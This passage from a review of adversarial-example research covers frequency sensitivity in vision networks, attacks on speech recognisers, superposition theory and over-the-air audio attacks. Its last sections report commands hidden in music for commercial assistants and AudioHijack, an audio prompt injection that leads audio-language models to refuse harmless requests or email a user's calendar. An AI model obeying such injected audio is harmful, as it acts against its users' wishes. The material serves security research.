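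The human curve was 1.0 octave wide, about the same as earlier studies had found for letters and simple stripes. The network curves ranged from 2.3 to almost 6 octaves. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the highest frequency in the human band was twice the lowest, while in the networks' bands it was between about 5 and 63 times the lowest. Noise too fine or too coarse to bother people can therefore still disrupt a network. The narrowest network band belonged to a vision transformer, and the widest to an adversarially trained network.

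Fourteen people is a small group, but their individual results were very similar. The more important limit is that adding noise to a frequency band is a different test from removing the band, and Subramanian and colleagues point out that the two methods give different results even in people. A network might make little use of fine detail in clean photographs and still fail when strong noise appears there, because it has not learned to ignore the noise.

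Yin and colleagues found that an even simpler kind of pattern, a regular wave, affects networks more than people. Adding certain waves to ImageNet photographs cut the networks' accuracy to below 10%. People could plainly see the waves but could still tell what the photographs showed. Making the waves did not require computing a gradient or tailoring them to a particular photograph.

### Speech without its faint parts

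A recording is a sum of waves, many of which contribute very little to what people hear. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) removed the waves that were weaker than a chosen threshold and rebuilt the recording from the rest. In one result, a recogniser transcribed "No Evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

Researchers tested recordings of 1,000 common English words on five speech recognisers, including two from Google and one from Facebook. As they raised the threshold, each system got at least 85% of the words wrong while the recordings remained, by their estimate, intelligible. They assumed that people could no longer understand a recording once it had more distortion than an older mobile phone network introduces, which they consider a cautious limit.

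A much smaller change could also spoil a whole sentence. When the researchers removed half of the components from a single speech sound, which lasted about 31 milliseconds on average, one of Google's systems transcribed "The emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple". The error spread because recognisers use the words they have already transcribed to predict the next ones. Vowels were the most vulnerable when the researchers removed individual frequencies.

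Abdullah and colleagues tested whether people still understood the speech by playing a one-minute conversation over the phone to 61 listeners, who wrote down what they heard. Average accuracy was 98% for the untouched parts and 90% for the altered parts. The researchers report no significant difference because their result, p = 0.024, missed their strict threshold of p < 0.01, but it would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. The 90% average is also inconsistent with their breakdown by speaker, which gives 91.8% for a male voice and 100% for a female voice. Listeners had a whole conversation for context, whereas the recognisers in the main test were given isolated words. Still, the drop of about eight percentage points is small compared with the effect on the recognisers.

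Most attacks add a pattern computed to mislead a model, so a failure could come from the new pattern alone. Abdullah and colleagues mainly removed sound instead, and they knew nothing about the internal workings of the commercial systems. If removing only faint components changes the transcript, those components must have affected it. The researchers conclude that recognisers have learned to depend on parts of speech that people do not need. *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (2023), which proposes a defence against the attack, starts from the same hypothesis.

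The way recognisers prepare sound probably contributes. Many take the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, partly to imitate human hearing. On a logarithmic scale, a drop from 0.01 to 0.0001 is as large as a drop from 100 to 1. Removing a faint sound from an otherwise quiet band can therefore change the model's input a great deal. In Deep Speech 2, a recogniser whose internal values the researchers could inspect, the relative change was largest in the early layers, which process the sound itself, and smaller in later layers, which combine information over time.

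But natural speech always contains faint components, so a recording without them is unlike anything in the training data. A model could fail because of these unnatural gaps, even if the missing sounds had never helped it to recognise a word. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) reports that software for cleaning up noisy medical speech often made newer systems' transcripts worse. In one test with added noise, a measure of Gemini's word errors rose from 11% to 58% after cleaning. The paper considers the same two possibilities, that the software removed subtle sounds that help recognition or that it added distortions people do not hear.

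Training a recogniser on altered speech would help to distinguish the explanations. If the recogniser fails only because altered speech is unfamiliar, such training should restore accuracy with few drawbacks. Abdullah and colleagues tried adversarial training, which made a recogniser only slightly more resistant and significantly less accurate. That result fits the view that the faint sounds are useful, though a better training method might have worked better.

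*Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) found that when speech becomes faster or slower, Whisper's errors do not change in the same way as those of human listeners. This difference has nothing to do with faint sounds. The cause could be the model's design or a lack of speech at varied speeds in its training data.

### People shown adversarial images

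If networks used only patterns that people cannot perceive, adversarial images should have no effect on people. Several experiments have tested this, and most have found a small effect.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people adversarial images for only 60 to 70 milliseconds. The perturbations were designed to fool several networks at once, each with an extra layer that imitated the human retina. The perturbations reduced people's accuracy by about 10%, according to the summary in Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the brain has no time to check its first impression in such a short glimpse, so it works more like a network that processes a picture in a single pass.

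Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. Many of these images looked like meaningless patterns, but people chose the machine's label more often than they would have by chance. Guessing the machine's label is easier than recognising an object. Someone who would never call a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus might still guess that a machine would, if the other option were a fruit.

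Researchers disputed the choice of options and images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran five more experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and networks, and its level depended on the images and the design of the test. For some methods of making adversarial images, they found no agreement. The original result therefore shows that people can sometimes work out why a machine gave an answer, but not that they see such images the same way the machine does.

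In the forced-choice experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, participants compared two altered versions of one photograph, so a general loss of image quality could not explain their choices. The perturbations moved people's choices in the same direction as a network's, but only two percentage points above chance, compared with about 35 for the network. This suggests that people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks use heavily.

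Menn and colleagues looked for those shared patterns in the perturbations. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they used 270 networks to compute perturbations for ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph, then averaged all 2,700 results. A perturbation from one network usually looks like noise, but the average often showed a recognisable shape, such as the outline of a shark, with light and dark reversed. Adding this average to the photograph reduces the contrast of the features that identify the shark.

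The researchers then showed 48 people the averaged perturbations without the photographs and with the contrast increased. Participants chose from 20 classes and picked the original photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The 80.7% excludes the best and worst participant in each of four groups. A network that had not contributed to the averages correctly classified 56.0% of the same perturbations, but only 5.5% of those from a single network.

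Perturbing the object, the part visible in the averaged perturbation, reduced accuracy more than perturbing the background. When Menn and colleagues limited the perturbation to the area covered by the object, the average accuracy of four networks fell from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. When they perturbed only the background, it fell to between 60.6% and 69.0%. No pixel value changed by more than about 5 levels out of 255.

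These results suggest that adversarial perturbations contain some patterns that are meaningful to people. However, averaging over 270 networks removes the patterns peculiar to each one, including the kind of quirk that Nakkiran isolated. It leaves the patterns that the networks share, which people can recognise only after amplification. A perturbation from a single network may work mostly through other patterns.

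### Does reliance on texture or fine detail make a model easy to fool?

Controlled stimuli mostly show how much a model relies on a pattern, which is a separate question from how easily a small change can reverse that pattern. A texture can be robust. A small perturbation can't erase a zebra's stripes, for example, because the black and white differ by far more than 8 levels out of 255. A network can also compute something about an object's shape in a way that a small change disrupts. Evidence that networks use texture and fine detail therefore doesn't establish that this is why small changes fool them.

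If reliance on texture were the main weakness, networks trained to resist small changes should rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues compared 12 such adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with an ordinary one. On the older conflict images, adversarial training increased the preference for shape more than methods designed to do so. On the new images, it did not significantly change that preference (p = 0.489), and the networks did not become better at recognising either cue. With only 12 networks, the comparison could have missed a modest shift, but it shows that robustness does not require a large improvement in the use of shape.

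Subramanian and colleagues compared networks of the same design with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Unexpectedly, as resistance to attacks rose, the frequency band became wider and less like the human one. Among all 76 networks, those with narrower bands tended to rely more on shape, but band width did not predict resistance to attacks. The researchers still suggest that narrowing the band might make networks more robust. Their adversarially trained networks showed the opposite pattern, so testing this would need an experiment that changes the width directly.

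Wang and colleagues smoothed the filters in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network to make it less sensitive to high-frequency detail. Under an attack of about 8 levels out of 255, accuracy rose from 0.3% to only 8.6%, while accuracy on untouched pictures fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% without it. This smoothing is a crude method, but it should have helped more if high frequencies were the main cause of the network's vulnerability.

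Adversarial perturbations are not always fine-grained. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output. These were mostly high frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but low to middle ones for networks trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet's larger photographs, even low-frequency perturbations could be invisible to people. Many early studies used only CIFAR-10, which helps explain why researchers came to think of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise.

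The difference seems to depend on which frequencies are useful for classifying the pictures in each dataset. Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on pictures that lacked 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 35 on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks needed the low frequencies most, and attackers could do the most damage by changing those frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the model matters as well as the data, since the perturbations that fool a network have lower frequencies when the network relies more on low frequencies.

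Filtering out fine detail is a poor defence because an ordinary network has weaknesses at nearly all frequencies, and an attacker who cannot use the high ones can search among the low ones. Yin and colleagues note that several researchers had proposed JPEG compression, which discards some high frequencies, and that it failed against attackers who took it into account.

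## Measurements inside networks: more features than neurons

Tests with controlled pictures and recordings show which patterns affect a model's answers, but not how the model stores them. Some researchers have looked inside networks and proposed that networks are fragile because of how they store these patterns, or features. A network can store more features than it has neurons, the units that make up its layers. In this kind of storage, called superposition, several features share the same neurons, so a change to one feature also affects the others.

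### How features share neurons

A layer with 20 neurons produces 20 numbers for each input, which define a point in a 20-dimensional space. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. If a picture shows pointed ears, the point moves in the "pointed ears" direction, and the next layer detects the feature by measuring how far the point lies in that direction.

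In 20 dimensions, at most 20 directions can all be at right angles to one another. If the layer has a 21st feature, at least two directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up part of another. The overlap of two directions is 0 if they are at right angles, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. For 100 directions in 20 dimensions, the typical size of an overlap (the square root of the average squared overlap) is at least 0.2. Wider layers can have much smaller overlaps, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

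Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks use this extra room. They trained networks to pass a list of features through a few neurons and then rebuild the list. With two neurons and five features that were usually present, a network stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, but the overlap does little harm if the features are rarely present together.

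Larger networks also often have fewer dimensions than features. For example, a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and that all directions have length 1. Reading feature j then gives

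aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference.

Suppose a network has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and the overlap between any two is either 0.2 or −0.2. Feature j is absent, and three other features are present at strength 0.5. Each contributes 0.1 or −0.1 to the reading for feature j, so the interference is at most 0.3. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.3 and replacing any negative result with zero.

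An attacker now changes each of the other 99 features by just 0.05, up where the overlap is positive and down where it is negative. This adds 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 to the reading. Even after the subtraction, the network registers feature j at a strength of at least 0.39, even though that feature is absent. If the 99 changes had random signs, they would typically shift the reading by only 0.1.

The arithmetic is the same as for a weighted sum of pixels, but superposition adds a reason why the harmful weights exist. The overlaps between features persist because they let the network store more features, and their effects rarely add up on ordinary inputs.

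*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) expresses the average interference between two features as the product of their overlap, how often they are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features that overlap heavily but never occur together in ordinary data cause no interference on that data. Training on it does little to separate them, but an attacker can activate both at once.

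### Toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons

Elhage and colleagues also attacked their small networks. Without superposition, a network rebuilds the first feature using the weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, and an attacker can use every nonzero entry. The researchers allowed perturbations 10% as long as the average input. As superposition increased, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

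A short calculation suggests why. If k features of equal length are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squares of the weights for one feature add up to k/m. Ignoring the step that filters out small readings, the largest squared error that an attack of a given length can cause in that feature is proportional to k/m, so it is five times as large for 100 features in 20 dimensions as for 20. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can remain the best solution even with unlimited data.

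Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks to pass 100 features through 20 neurons and varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. The rarer the features were, the more of them a network stored and the more damage an attack did. With the attack Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

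Vulnerability dropped for a while when the networks' features formed opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with only one other. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs on which the attack is tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks with rare features look less vulnerable than they are. A second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on the same kind of data, with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair that the researchers examined closely, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

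The robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others, but adversarial training might also help in ways unrelated to superposition. Elhage and colleagues had found that adversarial training removed superposition completely only when the perturbations were 80% as long as the input, which is far too large for people to overlook.

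### Indirect measurements in image classifiers

Researchers know the features in the toy models because they created them. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure, the errors made by a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's outputs from a long list of possible features, using only a few for each input. Its errors should be larger if the layer stores more features or if they overlap more.

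Researchers trained autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18 that had received different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. The autoencoder's error was lower for the more robust versions, whether it could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition in a real network.

The researchers changed ResNet18's robustness through adversarial training and then measured the autoencoder's error. This does not show that superposition made the ordinary network fragile. To test that, they would have had to change the amount of superposition and see whether robustness changed, as they had done in the toy models, but they had no method for doing so in ResNet18.

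Gorton and Lewis could not think of another reason for the error to fall, but a later study of a language model suggests one. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, gave copies of GPT-2 Small further training with and without attacks. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the more robust copy. However, the activity in that copy also varied mainly along fewer directions, which could by itself make it easier to rebuild. Elimadi treats this as further evidence that the robust model's internal activity is simpler, but it does not establish that the model's features overlap less.

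Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active in ResNet18. In the network's last stage, a strong attack that takes many small steps raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, raised it only to 128. The multi-step attack may exploit overlaps more effectively, but an autoencoder might also spread any unfamiliar activity over many features.

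Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They used autoencoders to calculate each feature's share pᵢ of a layer's total activity, and defined the effective number of features as

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. The researchers measure superposition by dividing F by the number of neurons.

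Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to 100% with two classes but reduced it by up to 60% with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but grew as much as fourfold in the deep ones. This growth disappeared in a network a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one with a hard task or few neurons drops some. This may explain the difference from the earlier ResNet18 result, since ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10. Their findings contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. The findings do not rule out harmful overlaps, because F measures how evenly the activity is spread over the features, not how much an attacker can gain from combining them.

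### How the data shape the overlap

Stevinson and colleagues studied a task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. After every attack, they could recalculate the correct label to check that it had not changed. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer neurons than classes.

The layout of the class directions in this layer determines the best attack. To move an input from class j to class k, an attacker should change each piece of evidence in proportion to

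vᵢ · (w_k − w_j),

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that evidence, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which it reads the two classes. Attacks that followed the gradient closely matched this formula. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average match was between 0.92 and 0.97.

Two networks with the same numbers of classes and neurons can have different weaknesses, depending on the directions in which they store the classes. Suppose that both store class 1 in the direction (1, 0) and class 2 in the direction (0, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), evidence for it affects the scores of classes 1 and 2 equally, so changing it doesn't help an attacker turn one into the other. If class 3 instead has the direction (0.71, −0.71), removing one unit of evidence for it raises the score of class 2 relative to class 1 by 1.41 units,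 whereas adding one unit of evidence for class 2 itself raises it by only 1.

To find out what determines the layout, the researchers varied how evidence for different classes occurred together. The evidence was independent, linked in pairs of classes, or linked in a cycle in which neighbouring classes often appeared together. For each kind of data, they compared networks trained from different starting weights.

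| Links between classes | Similarity of layouts | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity figures are correlations for networks with six classes and two neurons. They suggest how the data could cause attacks to transfer. Strong links between classes lead separately trained networks to learn similar layouts, so an attack that exploits one layout also works on the others. If one layout is a rotated copy of another, the best attack is identical for both.

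In this task, superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples. When the layer had as many neurons as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two neurons, accuracy under attack was 75.8% for four classes and 11.1% for eight.

Image classifiers gave a less clear result. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The layout of the class directions predicted such side effects well when the narrow layer had two neurons (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16).

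But the wider layer did little to protect the network. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2 levels out of 255.

| Neurons before the class scores | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With ten neurons, each of the ten classes could have its own direction, and the average overlap between class directions was 0.12, compared with about 0.61 for two neurons. But the attack still eliminated 85% of the network's correct answers, compared with 80% for two neurons. Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore can't be the main reason these networks fail. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, which the experiment did not control for. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability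 but has not been shown to be necessary, since an attack will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

### Superposition as the main cause

Gorton and Lewis seriously consider whether superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it could explain why adversarial examples exist, why they look like noise, why they transfer between networks and why adversarial training reduces accuracy. Elhage and colleagues listed similar arguments in 2022, but were reluctant to say how much superposition matters in practice, because other theories also explain adversarial examples.

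Linear classifiers are strong evidence against the claim that superposition causes all adversarial examples. The logistic regression that mislabelled 99% of attacked digits computes a single score directly from the pixels, so it has no hidden layer in which features could share neurons. Broadening "superposition" to cover any score that depends on many pixels would restate the problem without explaining it.

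The linear case fits better with the broader idea of feature compression, which *Trust but Verify* (2019) also applies to linear formulas. But compression alone is not enough to cause fragility either. Superposition is a more specific claim because it requires the network to keep several features that it can still read separately.

### Superposition and non-robust features

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, while superposition is a way a network stores its features. Either can cause fragility without the other. In the example with 10,000 weak features, a linear classifier fails under attack even though every feature has its own input number. In the task with evidence for several classes, the network is fragile only when it has too few neurons.

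Patterns in the data and the network's layout could work together to fool an image classifier. A photograph of a cat may contain a faint pattern that is more common in dogs, and the network's layout would affect how much that pattern raises the dog score. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile in one where it overlaps with them. Under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, a feature's robustness depends on the data and the allowed size of the change, not on how a network stores the feature.

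The relabelled-data result suggests that the overlaps are not purely accidental. Gorton and Lewis explain the result by arguing that the perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful in themselves. Their explanation is plausible if the overlaps follow real relationships in the data.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how that can happen. They trained networks to store which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When neurons were scarce, or when training discouraged large weights, the networks stored related words in similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped them reconstruct "Christmas". This overlap is useful because the two words often appear together, but an attacker could exploit it by adding faint traces of many words related to Christmas. The perturbation would work through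 interference, and it would also contain real evidence about when "Christmas" appears.

If the data have no such structure, each network forms its own overlaps, and attacks rarely transfer. These attacks resemble the bugs that Nakkiran produced. Superposition might therefore produce both kinds of adversarial example, depending on how closely the overlaps follow the data. But related features do not always overlap more. In the experiment with linked pairs of classes, the networks stored the two classes of each pair at right angles, which kept them from interfering.

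Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts experimentally. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. The test used toy networks with 20 neurons and 100 features, 30 meant to be robust and 70 non-robust. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, a network with ordinary training kept all 100, so the attacks during training must have caused the loss.

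The design partly builds in this result. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, so a robust feature had a strength of at least 4.7 whenever it was present, while a non-robust one never exceeded 0.2. The attack could change the input by 10% of its average length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. That was several times more than it needed to erase any single non-robust feature, but too little to erase even one robust feature. Dropping the weak features also added little to the network's error, which measured only how accurately it rebuilt the numbers, since it had no labels to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup only approximates the features that classifiers use.

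In another experiment in the same paper, all 100 features had the same range of strengths, but adversarially trained networks still dropped more features than ordinary ones did. The dropped features tended to have more harmful overlaps with the others, so a network may drop a feature because of how the feature is stored, even if it is no easier to reverse in the data than the others.

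## Trials with speech recognisers and smart speakers

Someone who alters a sound file controls exactly what the recogniser receives, but when a sound is played in a room, the loudspeaker, the walls and the microphone all change it. Carlini and Wagner's 1,000 successful attacks in 2018 used only files. Other researchers have since tested whether such sounds still fool recognisers when played aloud, and whether people nearby notice them.

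### How speech differs from pictures

Planting a sentence in a recording takes far more control than changing an image label, because a speech recogniser makes many decisions per recording. DeepSpeech, for example, makes 50 per second. If each decision independently had a 99% chance of coming out as the attacker planned, all 150 decisions in a three-second recording would do so only 22% of the time. Some wrong decisions would not change the transcript, though, because DeepSpeech merges repeated letters and drops blanks.

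Newer systems also base each word on the previous ones, so an attack that fails on one word can spoil the rest of the attacker's planned sentence. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* that this design makes older attack methods ineffective against speech translators. They also noticed that these translators turn pure music into specific sentences, although a person would hear no words in it.

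Making a recogniser produce a wrong transcript (an untargeted attack) is much easier than making it produce words the attacker chose (a targeted attack). The usual measure of damage is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. A rate of 78% means that most of the transcript is wrong, but the attacker may not have chosen any of the words in it.

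Playing the sound in a room makes both kinds of attack harder. At 16,000 samples per second, an echo whose path is 3.4 metres longer than the direct one arrives about 160 samples late. The microphone records the perturbation together with many such delayed copies of it. Changes that all pushed the output in one direction can then partly cancel, much as random changes do. The attacker also can't predict exactly when the recording will start, so the recogniser may cut the sound into frames at different points than the attacker planned.

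### Hiding a sound behind a louder one

Because of auditory masking, an attacker can make a larger change without anyone hearing it.

Suppose a listener can just hear a hiss of 5 decibels in a pause between words, but a loud vowel hides any sound of similar pitch below 40 decibels. If the same limit applies throughout the recording, the perturbation must stay below 5 decibels to go unheard. If the limit follows this masking instead, it rises to 40 decibels during the vowel, which is 56 times the amplitude. The attacker can then put most of the perturbation in the vowel and leave the pauses almost untouched.

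*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) builds on a method that Schönherr and colleagues proposed in 2018. A program estimates the hearing threshold for each frequency at each moment of the recording. The search for a perturbation then penalises only the part of it that rises above the threshold.

However, the thresholds apply to the sound in the file, and a loudspeaker may weaken the vowel more than the sound it is supposed to hide. A defender can also exploit masking by filtering out sounds that people cannot hear, since a recogniser does not need them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) left this kind of attack out of their comparisons in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* because earlier work had shown that simple filters easily remove the hidden sound.

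### Songs, wake words and listeners, 2018 to 2023

*CommanderSong* (2018) hid commands in songs. The commands worked more often when the perturbation was louder relative to the song. A silent recording could also carry a command, so the song mainly kept listeners from noticing it. According to *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), the method also fooled the commercial recogniser iFlytek with sounds made for a different system.

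*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes listening tests with six recordings that a recogniser had transcribed as the hidden phrase every time. Twenty-five people listened to each recording three times. For one recording, only 32% noticed anything abnormal, and their comments included that the music seemed fuzzy or that there were birds in the background. For five of the six recordings, only one or two people identified the hidden phrase.

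*Adversarial Music* (2019) describes an attack on a commercial smart speaker. The researchers built a stand-in for the wake-word detector in Amazon's Alexa from published details. They then composed background music that stopped a real Alexa from responding to its wake word. Popular guitar music at the same volume did not stop it. This failure is the opposite of the unintended wake-ups that happen in ordinary use. The attack is also easier than making a speech recogniser hear a chosen sentence, since the detector only has to decide whether the wake word is present.

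Hiding the command better often made an attack less reliable. In *Disappeared Command* (2022), attacks on recognisers that the researchers had never queried succeeded 81.57% of the time. When they added music to mask the command, most volunteers could not clearly make out the words, but the success rate fell to 69.27%.

Distance also affects what people notice. In the *PhantomSound* study (2023), 20 volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while they listened to perturbations from four distances. At close range, most heard the sounds but fewer than half found them abnormal. At 2 metres, 10% found them abnormal. A more distant loudspeaker also produces a weaker signal at the microphone, so the lower percentage matters only if the attack still works from there.

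### Tests through the air in 2026

Protopopov tested how well an attack could both work and stay unheard. The attacker had white-box access to the target recogniser, the openly available Wav2Vec2. A small portable speaker played each sound ten times and a laptop's built-in microphone recorded it. An attempt counted as a success only if the transcript matched the planned sentence exactly.

The table shows how the result depended on masking and on which distortions the attack had allowed for. The last column gives the word error rate against the sentence the attacker intended, so lower is better for the attacker.

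| Masking | Distortions allowed for | Exact matches in ten plays | Error against planned sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rooms, devices and timing | 0 | 44% |
| Some | Rooms, devices and timing | 4 | 9% |
| Some | Rooms and timing | 2 | 20% |
| Some | Rooms and devices | 1 | 24% |
| Some | Devices and timing | 0 | 87% |

Echoes were the largest obstacle. An attack that allowed for the other distortions but ignored echoes failed almost completely. Protopopov expected masking to weaken the attack, because it limits how loud the perturbation can be, but the attack became more effective. The extra computation may explain this. The program increased the masking only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, so the search for the better-hidden sound took 11.5 hours instead of one.

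Even with full knowledge of the model, this attack worked in fewer than half of the plays, and listeners could still hear the result as noise. The program had reached only 15% of the intended masking strength, and computation grew exponentially as the masking increased.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, had more success with an untargeted attack. They slightly altered a neural network's internal description of the speech and generated a new recording from it, rather than adding noise to the original recording. They played 100 English sentences by three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23% for the altered recordings and 7.45% for unaltered ones played and recorded the same way, so the room and the equipment caused only a small part of the errors.

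Liao and colleagues checked whether regenerating speech itself confuses a recogniser. When they regenerated the speech without trying to cause errors, the rate on files was only 6.6%. People also understood the altered recordings. Ten volunteers transcribed them with a word error rate of 5.47% and judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered recordings indistinguishable.

This attack also shows how much a defence can depend on the kind of change it is designed for. Adversarial training cut the word error rate of the recogniser Whisper-small from 61% to 9% under a standard attack, but only from 75% to 71% under the new one. The training had prepared the recogniser for small additions to the sound wave, whereas the new attack replaced the whole wave with a similar one.

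The playback test used a fixed volume and a phone facing the loudspeaker, so its result may not apply to a smart speaker across a noisy kitchen. The test also does not show that anyone could make a device carry out a chosen command.

### How stealthy attacks on commercial assistants are

In *Hearing Without Noticing?* (ICML, 2026), Xu, Wei and colleagues hid commands of their choice in music and played it to the commercial assistants Gemini, Alexa and China's Doubao. Every attack succeeded. In their comparison, two earlier methods, KENKU and Occam, succeeded 100% and 77.78% of the time respectively.

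The earlier methods were much easier to notice. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which only 10.78% of listeners thought the altered audio sounded normal, and another in which 46% could identify the hidden commands. In their own study with 200 participants, 55.6% took the new sounds for harmless audio and 10.37% detected speech in them. Almost half still noticed that something was wrong, but fewer might notice at home, where people listen less closely than in a test.

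Xu and colleagues argue that loudness is a poor guide to what people notice. A smooth sound can go unnoticed even when it is audible, whereas irregular peaks attract attention. They also found that dense electronic music hides a command better than soft piano music. But *CommanderSong* had reported the fewest complaints for soft music. The two studies used different songs and attacks, so there may be no single best kind of music for hiding commands.

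Music altered to carry a spoken command has worked on commercial products, but this is only limited evidence that recognisers rely on patterns people cannot hear. The alteration makes the music acoustically similar to the command, so some recognisable speech may remain. Where listeners can make out the command, the recogniser may be using the same sounds they do.

### AudioHijack and models that act on what they hear

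Some assistants now use a large audio-language model, which takes in recordings directly and can answer questions about them or use other software. This creates a new risk. If a user asks the assistant to summarise a meeting recording that someone else has altered, the altered sound could make the assistant do something the user never requested.

Chen and colleagues presented a method called AudioHijack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They used it to attack 13 openly available models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Gemma-3n. They had full access to the models but did not know what the user would ask, so they tested each altered recording with 100 requests they had not used to make it.

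Chen and colleagues tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing a harmless request to sending a user's calendar by email. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. The attacks worked least well on SpeechGPT, which misbehaved as planned in only 15% to 42% of tests. It converts sound into a sequence of units from a list of 1,000, while two similar models use lists of more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues suggest that the short list left them too few ways to alter its input. Voxtral-Mini sometimes asked the user for confirmation before sending an email, which reduced the success of that attack to 59%.

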